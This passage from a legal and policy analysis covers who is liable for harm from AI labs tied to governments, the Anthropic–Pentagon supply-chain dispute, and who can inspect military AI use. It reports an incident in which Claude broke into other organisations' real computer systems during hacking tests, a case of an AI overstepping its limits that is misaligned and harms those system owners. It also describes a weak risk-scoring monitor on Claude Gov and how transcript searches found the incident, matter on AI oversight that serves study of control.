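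The government has used the exception to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos and Agent Orange. The U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* also rules out claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. Under *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a claim is foreign if the injury happened abroad. If a federal lab's model killed people in Canada, their families could not sue under the act, even if every mistake had happened in Illinois. Soldiers generally can't sue under it for injuries in the course of their service.

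Congress could make a public lab easier to sue by choosing a different legal form. In the Supreme Court case *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a man sued a government-owned power company after his boat hit a power line that its workers were raising from a river. Congress had allowed the company to "sue and be sued" and had exempted it from the Federal Tort Claims Act, including the Act's exception for discretionary functions. The Court held that such a company is as liable as a private one for its commercial activities. The government-owned company might keep some immunity for governmental activities, but only if a suit would gravely interfere with them.

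If Congress nationalized OpenAI on these terms, people could sue over a chatbot it sold to the public, much as they can now. Suing over a classified cyber operation would be harder. If Congress turned the company into an ordinary agency, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, victims would face the discretionary-function exception. A 5 percent government stake would not change OpenAI's liability, because the company would still be private.

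### When a private lab works under contract

The Federal Tort Claims Act does not make the government liable for harm caused by independent contractors. Whether a contractor is independent depends mainly on whether the government controls the details of its daily work. A company runs Argonne National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, so victims would probably have to sue the company instead of the department. Contractors don't share the government's immunity, but they have some defences if they followed the government's instructions.

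The oldest of these defences comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company building dikes for the government on the Missouri River washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The company was not liable because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions. A lab could use the same defence if it modified a model exactly as the Pentagon lawfully ordered. The defence would fail if the order was illegal, so a lab that helps with a surveillance programme risks liability if the programme is unlawful.

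In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 2026), a company that ran an immigration detention centre invoked *Yearsley* against detainees who said the company had forced them to clean without pay. The trial judge rejected the defence, finding that the government had not told the company to adopt those work rules. The Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so the company could not appeal until the trial court had decided the case. An AI lab that lost the same argument early on might have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before it could appeal.

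*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) deals with the design of military equipment. A Marine helicopter copilot survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, partly because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for such a design if it meets three conditions:

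1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that a government officer considered the feature that caused the harm. The Court added the third because a manufacturer might otherwise hide a danger to avoid losing the contract. The defence generally doesn't cover stock models or features that the specifications don't address.

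In the most recent case, the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a soldier sued a contractor whose Afghan employee had built a bomb at Bagram Airfield and killed five people. The Army had found that the contractor left the man unsupervised, against Army instructions. The Court ruled by six votes to three that the link to combat alone did not bar the suit, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. Justice Samuel Alito objected that the contractor would blame the military, demand sensitive documents and question commanders about wartime decisions. A lab that, for example, neglected monitoring it had promised the Pentagon would now find it hard to escape a lawsuit on the grounds that the harm involved combat.

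### A model with its refusals removed

Suppose the Pentagon orders a special version of a lab's model for research on defence against biological weapons. The specifications require it to answer questions about dangerous pathogens that the public version refuses. A military researcher follows the model's advice, a pathogen escapes, and people in a nearby town die. Their families sue the lab, arguing that a careful developer would have kept the refusals.

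The lab must first show that *Boyle* applies. The case concerned equipment, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, limits the defence to military equipment. A model that the lab installs on the Pentagon's own computers looks like equipment, but access through the lab's cloud, with support from its engineers, looks more like a service. For a service, the lab would probably rely on *Yearsley*, which also protects the lab only for what the government told it to do.

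To meet the first condition, the lab needs more than a general instruction to be helpful. A document that lists which refusals to remove, and that an officer has checked against test results, would probably be precise enough. An any-lawful-use clause probably would not be, because it governs how the customer may use the model, not how the lab must build it. Justice William Brennan warned in his dissent in *Boyle* that approval might be a "rubber stamp" from an officer who never noticed the defect. The risk is greater with AI, since the lab may understand the model much better than the officer who approves it.

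The second condition is that the model does what the specifications require. Training a model to stop refusing one kind of request can change its behaviour elsewhere. If the Pentagon asked only for answers about pathogens, and the model also began to ignore its users' safety instructions, the lab would not have delivered what the government approved. If the model gave false information about how to contain a pathogen, the lab could not defend itself by saying that the Pentagon had asked it to remove refusals, because that request did not call for false information.

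The third condition depends on what the lab and the Pentagon knew. If the lab's tests had shown that the new version gave dangerous laboratory advice and the lab had said nothing, it would lose the defence unless the Pentagon already knew. The families would still have to prove that the lab was negligent and that its negligence caused the deaths, but the hidden test results would be strong evidence.

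| What happened | Can the lab use *Boyle*? |
|---|---|
| The lab knew of the danger and warned the Pentagon, which went ahead | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| The lab knew and said nothing, and the Pentagon did not know | No |
| The lab knew and said nothing, but the Pentagon had found the danger in its own tests | Probably, because the lab only has to report what the government doesn't know |
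| Nobody knew, because the lab had not tested for the danger | Probably, because the lab only has to report dangers it knows about |
| The Pentagon bought the lab's standard model without specifying the feature that caused the harm | No |

*Boyle* therefore gives a lab a reason to report the dangers it finds but little reason to look for them. The Court considered a stricter test, under which a contractor that had done much of the design would have to warn the government and tell it about safer alternatives. The majority rejected this test, partly because it would discourage contractors from helping with design. The test would suit AI better than helicopters, since a lab usually designs almost everything about its model.

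If the lab warned the Pentagon, the families could try to sue the government instead of the lab. But removing the refusals meant weighing the value of the research against its risks, so the discretionary-function exception would probably protect the government too. The families might then have nobody to sue, even though both the lab and the Pentagon knew of the danger.

### Secret evidence and indemnities

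Even a victim with a good claim may not be able to prove it. Under the state-secrets privilege, the US government can keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in a military plane crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report, even from the judge. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

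The privilege belongs to the government, but it can also end a suit against a private company. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), sailors and the families of sailors sued the makers of the Phalanx, an automated gun that had failed to protect the USS Stark from Iraqi missiles. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because a trial would have exposed military secrets. A suit over a classified AI model could easily end the same way, since both sides would need the model's specifications and test results. Some courts also dismiss a case when the privilege would deprive the defendant of a valid defence, so a lab could win dismissal because the documents supporting its *Boyle* defence were secret.

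An indemnity instead lets the victim sue but makes the government pay. Under Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, agencies can promise to cover a defence contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks beyond what its insurance pays. The head of the agency or military department must approve the promise. The indemnity does not cover losses caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's most senior managers. A lab whose executives deliberately hid a danger could therefore lose both its *Boyle* defence and its indemnity.

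An indemnity makes it more likely that victims will be paid, but it gives the lab less financial reason to be careful. The agency could reduce this problem by making the indemnity depend on an external audit, or by refusing to indemnify a model it considers too dangerous.

### When a foreign state owns the lab

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act gives foreign governments immunity in American courts. Under the U.S. Code, a separate company also has this immunity if a foreign state owns most of its shares or the company is an organ of the state. A Chinese state fund holds only a minority of DeepSeek, so DeepSeek would probably have no immunity. US prosecutors charged several companies in China's Pangang steel group, and an appeals court found that the companies had not shown they qualified for immunity, according to IP Update's *Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA)*.

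Humain is a harder case because the Supreme Court ruled in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003) that the state must own the shares itself, not through another company. If a court treated Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund as a separate company, Humain would have to show that it was an organ of the Saudi state.

A lab with immunity can still lose it through the exception for commercial activity. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) quotes three grounds for using this exception. The first is commercial activity in the United States, such as selling a model to a hospital in Texas. The second is an act in the United States connected with commercial activity elsewhere, such as careless safety testing in California for a model sold only in Saudi Arabia. The third is an act abroad, connected with commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States. If a criminal downloaded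 a foreign lab's model and used it to attack Chicago, the lab would argue that the criminal's decision made the effect indirect.

The suit must also be about the commercial activity. In *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015), a Californian who had bought a rail pass in the United States lost her legs in an accident in Austria. She could not sue Austria's state railway in an American court because her claim was about the accident, not the sale. If a foreign government used its own lab's model for espionage, the exception would probably not apply, because spying is not a commercial activity.

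A foreign state company can also appeal immediately if a court denies it immunity, as Stengel (2017) told a congressional advisory commission, whereas an American contractor whose *Yearsley* defense fails has to wait to appeal. A victim who wins against the state company may still struggle to collect, because the company may have few assets in the United States.

### When a lab's conduct counts as the state's own

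Governments can also bring claims against each other under international law, but they first have to show that the harmful conduct counts as a state's own. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom.

- **Article 4** covers state organs, such as a ministry or an army. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), it applies even if an AI system carried out the particular action. An army could not avoid responsibility by saying that its model chose the target.
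- **Article 5** covers bodies that are not state organs but have legal authority to exercise governmental power. A lab whose agents decided visa applications under such authority would fall under this article for those decisions, but not for its public chatbot.
- **Article 8** covers people or companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the Pentagon told a lab to carry out a particular cyberattack, the attack would count as the conduct of the United States, even if the government owned no shares in the lab.

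Owning a lab does not by itself make a state responsible for harm the lab causes. The International Law Commission's commentary treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise governmental power or the state directs the conduct in question. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice set a high standard for control. It found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels but was not responsible for all their abuses, because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. By the same reasoning, paying for a lab's computers would not make a state responsible for everything the lab did.

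A state-owned lab might claim immunity in an American court because a government owns it, while that government denies responsibility because the lab is a separate company. Both arguments could be right, since immunity can follow from ownership while responsibility depends on authority or control. Even if the lab's conduct counts as the state's, the state is responsible only if that conduct also breaks an international obligation. Victims usually can't bring the claim themselves and have to rely on their own government, which may have diplomatic reasons not to pursue it.

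### Whether the state will pay

Liability law mostly supports the view that state ties weaken outside checks, because victims can lose their claim when a government makes the dangerous decision. The size of the government's shareholding matters much less. A contractor with no state owner can have a complete defence, while a wholly government-owned company can be as liable as a private one. This also gives some support to the view that separation matters more than ownership, but only if the lab is subject to the same law as its private rivals, since moving its shares to another ministry would not give anyone a right to sue.

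Supporters of public ownership can reply that a right to sue is worth little if the lab is bankrupt. Even a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could lose most of its value after a disaster. The United States, by contrast, can pay virtually any judgment, according to the Congressional Research Service. It paid about $525 million in claims under the Federal Tort Claims Act in the 2022 fiscal year. But a government's wealth helps victims only if the government accepts liability or chooses to pay.

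The American nuclear tests of the 1950s and early 1960s show how long a government can take to decide to compensate people it has harmed. People who lived downwind sued over their cancers, and in 1984 a judge ruled for some of them. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 under the discretionary-function exception, which protects the government from suits over policy decisions. Congress had also redirected suits against the weapons-testing contractors to the government, which could use the same exception. In 1990 Congress set up a compensation programme, which at first paid $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers. The programme lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived it the following year.

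Congress has handled nuclear accidents differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government indemnifies the contractors at its nuclear sites but still lets victims sue them. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that this law prevented contractors at Hanford from using the *Boyle* defense against people who blamed their illnesses on the site's radiation. A similar law for AI could let victims sue a lab and have the government pay their damages. It would not make the process quick. The Hanford cases went on for more than two decades, partly because it was hard to prove what had caused each illness.

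## Whether a lab can keep its own safety limits under a defence contract

A contractor that follows the Pentagon's instructions may escape liability for the harm that results. Anthropic wanted to rule out some instructions in advance by keeping two safety limits in its contract. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and two American courts have since reached different results on the designation.

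### The two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The military policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon, which the court documents call the Department of War, didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

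The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

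Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet select and attack targets reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. The company also thought that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

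Some of these reasons are technical and others are political. The developer may know more than the customer about whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, but an AI company has no special authority on whether surveillance law is out of date. The courts decided the case on other grounds, so no judge has ruled on whether Claude was too unreliable for either use.

### The ultimatum

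Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

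The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence orders and put them ahead of other work. Hegseth never carried out this threat, so nobody knows whether a court would have upheld it. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have replied that it already had the model it wanted and that only a contract clause restricted how it could use it. Anthropic would have had a better argument against an order to retrain Claude, since a model without its usual safeguards would arguably be a new product.

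A forced order would have removed the lab's power to refuse. It might also have left victims of any harm without a claim against the lab, because the act protects companies from damages for what they do to comply with it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

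The formal designations came on 3 March under two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, grew out of worries in Congress in 2010 about malicious code and counterfeit parts in military systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology across the government. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because challenges under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

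### Judge Lin's ruling

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled that all three were unlawful. Her ruling doesn't stop the Pentagon from ending its contracts with Anthropic. She accepted that it may choose its own suppliers, but objected to the additional penalties.

The government's justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government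 then stopped claiming that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might secretly "poison" a future version.

Judge Lin doubted that officials believed even this. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

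She reached three main conclusions:

- **Retaliation.** The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to respond before officials barred it from federal work. The government showed no emergency that would excuse this, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models.
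- **Section 3252.** An open disagreement over contract terms is not sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The Pentagon also failed to explain why milder measures wouldn't work, and took its risk assessment from Michael, the negotiator, although its own rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The ban still worried customers while it was in force, and more than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic about the risk of being associated with the lab. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in total revenue in 2026. Judge Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

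### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. A dispute over a recent operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

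That dispute concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about its technology's role. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Judge Lin had given the episode little weight, because Anthropic took no action to stop the use and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the doubt it created.

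In response to evidence that Anthropic couldn't access installed models, the majority also reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic decides how each one behaves. Testing might catch an unwanted refusal, but the Pentagon would then have to choose between an outdated model and a new one that wouldn't do the job.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk because it had been honest about its restrictions. She also warned that whichever lab replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. She did not decide whether the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment.

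### How both rulings can stand

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, as the table shows.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The president's order, the ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
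| Does an honest motive help the lab? | Yes, because the law concerns covert, hostile acts | No, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why" |
| Did the lab have a fair hearing? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

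A company that openly builds limits into its product is a "person", and on the majority's reading it "manipulates" the product in a way that can deny the Pentagon some of its functions. It is not an adversary trying to subvert a military system. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition, Bot Mutiny reports.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without losing government work, and the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history, in which the two limits had been in place for years without trouble and officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk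 after the dispute became public.

Both explanations are plausible, because Anthropic's final refusal was also a public statement. The contract dispute was clearly necessary for what happened, since the Pentagon had worked willingly with a company whose views it knew. But a disagreement about terms doesn't explain why Michael's risk assessment included complaints about the press. The courts also addressed somewhat different questions. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Judge Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The majority found no causal link between the speech and the designation, so the government did not have to prove this.

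The majority's best evidence for its reading of the 2018 law is that Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person", which suggests that it wanted to cover more suppliers. The dissent's best evidence is that "manipulate" comes after sabotage and maliciously adding functions in the list of verbs, and courts often read a general word at the end of a list as similar in meaning to the words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

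The majority's reading would cover many products, because most commercial AI models refuse some requests and all of the leading labs train their models to do so. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what could count as a risk. CCIA represents technology companies and had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, but the uncertainty it describes is real. The court listed Claude's training not to help with biological and nuclear weapons among the model's restrictions. On the court's reasoning, even that safeguard might count as manipulation if it obstructed a government user. An agency would still have to find that excluding the lab was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

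The surviving designation keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and other companies' work for the Pentagon. The second restriction matters because the military had mostly used Claude through partners such as Palantir. Defence contractors can still use Claude for their civilian customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged the court to grant the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major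 cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the losing side could still go to the Supreme Court.

### The government's case

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that officials who answer to voters should decide how the military uses its equipment. A company can turn down the government's business, AFPI said, but it can't expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". It added that voters can't remove Amodei, and that a different chief executive might impose limits that most people would find absurd.

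There is also a practical argument against a lab keeping its own limits. Michael said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time. A commander can't plan an operation that depends on calling a supplier for permission. Even a clear written limit can be hard to apply in combat, where a system defending a ship against missiles may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot.

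Although Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, it still relied on Claude for its classified work. This gave Anthropic more power in the short run than an ordinary supplier would have.

Officials also argued that the limits were unnecessary. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Pentagon didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, although accepting them might have encouraged other suppliers to set their own limits.

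This part of the government's case is weaker, because American law doesn't clearly prohibit everything Anthropic wanted to rule out. Government agencies have bought Americans' location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. The main restriction on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

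An any-lawful-use clause ties the lab's limits to whatever the law and the Pentagon's policies allow at the time. Government lawyers also make the initial decision about what is lawful, often in secret. The democratic argument for the clause would be much stronger if Congress had settled these questions. Sen. Schiff's HALO Act would settle some of them.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published extracts the next day. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction mostly repeats the "lawful purposes" clause, which already excludes uses that the law forbids. The Pentagon could still use a model to direct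 a weapon if neither the law nor its own policy required human control.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. The published text partly supports this. It cites the 2023 version of the weapons directive by date, but the phrase about "Department policy" has no date.

After criticism from users and staff, OpenAI obtained stronger wording on surveillance in early March. Under the new wording, its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon agreed that this includes deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This adds a protection, since existing law doesn't clearly forbid such tracking. But because of the word "intentionally", the ban might not cover a system that collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners.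 OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its models under the agreement without a change to the contract.

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well. It runs the models in the cloud, controls its own safety filters and involves engineers with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't provide. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken over the work, but it is still fair to ask how much the filters could block if the Pentagon insisted that a use was lawful. But filters that OpenAI controls could stop a forbidden use, which Anthropic's contract terms could not. That also gives OpenAI more power than Anthropic had to "deny" the Pentagon a function, so the D.C. Circuit's reading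 of the 2018 law could apply to OpenAI too.

Google has not published its terms. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the government use its models in classified work for any lawful purpose. The contract reportedly says that the models are not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. If the report is right, the limits express a shared intention more than a duty Google could enforce.

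Elon Musk's xAI agreed in February to allow all lawful uses of its models in classified work, according to Axios. xAI has published no contract text, and there is no public sign that it asked for additional limits.

| Lab | Lawful uses it excluded | Control over safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, until the Pentagon cancelled its contracts | Trained refusals in each new model, but no access once the Pentagon had installed it |
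| OpenAI | Intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data; on weapons, nothing that law and policy allow | Keeps its own filters and runs the models in the cloud |
| Google | None that it can enforce, according to press reports | Must help change the settings on request, according to press reports |
| xAI | None known | Not public |

Competition between the labs weakened each one's bargaining position. Once xAI and OpenAI had accepted the clause, the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, and Google had less to gain by refusing. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, though only in a personal capacity.

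### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies in March 2026. The draft clause would require a supplier to license its AI system for any lawful government purpose, and would override the supplier's ordinary commercial terms. It would also bar the system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies.

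The ban on refusals goes further than an ordinary any-lawful-use clause. A lab can accept all lawful uses and still deliver a model that declines some requests, as most models do. Under GSA's draft, such a refusal could breach the contract, depending largely on what "discretionary" means. A lab could argue that a safeguard isn't discretionary if a state law requires the lab to follow the safety framework that contains it. GSA might disagree, because the lab wrote that framework itself.

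In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which shows why agencies might want such a clause. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, while a stranger may not. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to negotiate an exception that made the model suitable for the CDC and kept the safeguard for other agencies. Judge Lin found no evidence that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

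The draft would also have barred suppliers from training models on government data and required them to report security incidents within 72 hours. These rules would mainly have protected the government's information. They would not have required a lab to test whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

### What a contract can add and remove

A government contract can require more of a lab than any current American statute does. The Pentagon already tests each version of Claude before using it, with prompts that imitate real operations. It could also demand a fixed level of reliability or human approval of particular decisions, and refuse to pay without them. A contract can limit the government too, as OpenAI's clause on purchased data does. These duties last only as long as the contract, and the two parties can agree to drop them without telling anyone.

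A contract can also remove the limits a lab has set in its usage policy and, under a clause like GSA's, those it has built into the model. In California, a federal contract may excuse a lab from part of its published safety framework. But the contract can't make an illegal use legal, and it doesn't change the lab's obligations for the models it sells to other customers.

A lab has more trouble enforcing a contract than the government does. If the government breaks a limit on use, the lab first has to find out, which is difficult when the work is classified. It can then sue or stop supplying the model, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a threat to stop supplying it might itself support a finding of supply-chain risk.

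A lab can therefore keep its own limits only while the customer accepts them. If Anthropic won before the full D.C. Circuit, a lab would lose less business by refusing to drop its limits, because the Pentagon could no longer use the 2018 law to exclude a lab that is open about them from other companies' defence work. The Pentagon could still buy from a lab with fewer limits, as even Judge Lin accepted.

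## Who can inspect a lab that works for or belongs to the state

A lab can't enforce a limit on military use if it never learns how the military uses its model, so someone else has to inspect that use. The inspector needs access to the model and its records, enough expertise to interpret them, and permission to publish the result. People with all three are rare in classified work. A Pentagon official with full access may lack the expertise to judge the records, and an outside researcher who has it may not be allowed to see them.

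### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, in March 2025. Claude Gov has less monitoring than the commercial Claude, according to the Northern District of California's order in Anthropic's lawsuit.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and makes customers accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards consist only of a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't stop the model from answering, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The usage policy exists only in the contract.

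If a military analyst had used Claude Gov to build profiles of thousands of Americans, which the contract prohibited, the monitor might have given the prompts high scores. Only the Pentagon or the contractors hosting the model could have acted on those scores, and Anthropic would probably never have found out about the profiling.

When the Pentagon and its cloud providers test a new version of Anthropic's model, they compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests, so the testers are independent of the lab, but they are also its customer and the companies that host its model. They have good reason to check that the model works and is secure, but much less reason to check whether the Pentagon could use it for something the contract forbids.

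A lab's safety staff can examine a commercial model or an internal test far more thoroughly than a government deployment, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In July 2026 the company reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic couldn't run a search like that on Claude Gov, because it doesn't have the transcripts. The Pentagon could, if it kept them and had people who knew what to look for.

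Classification also prevents safety staff with clearances from asking colleagues without clearances for help. But federal law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial danger to public health or safety. Other private employees may lack this protection. An employee with classified evidence must use a channel cleared to receive it, and could go to prison for giving it to a journalist.

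### Private evaluators

Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's work shows how much a lab will let outsiders see when the main obstacle is commercial secrecy.

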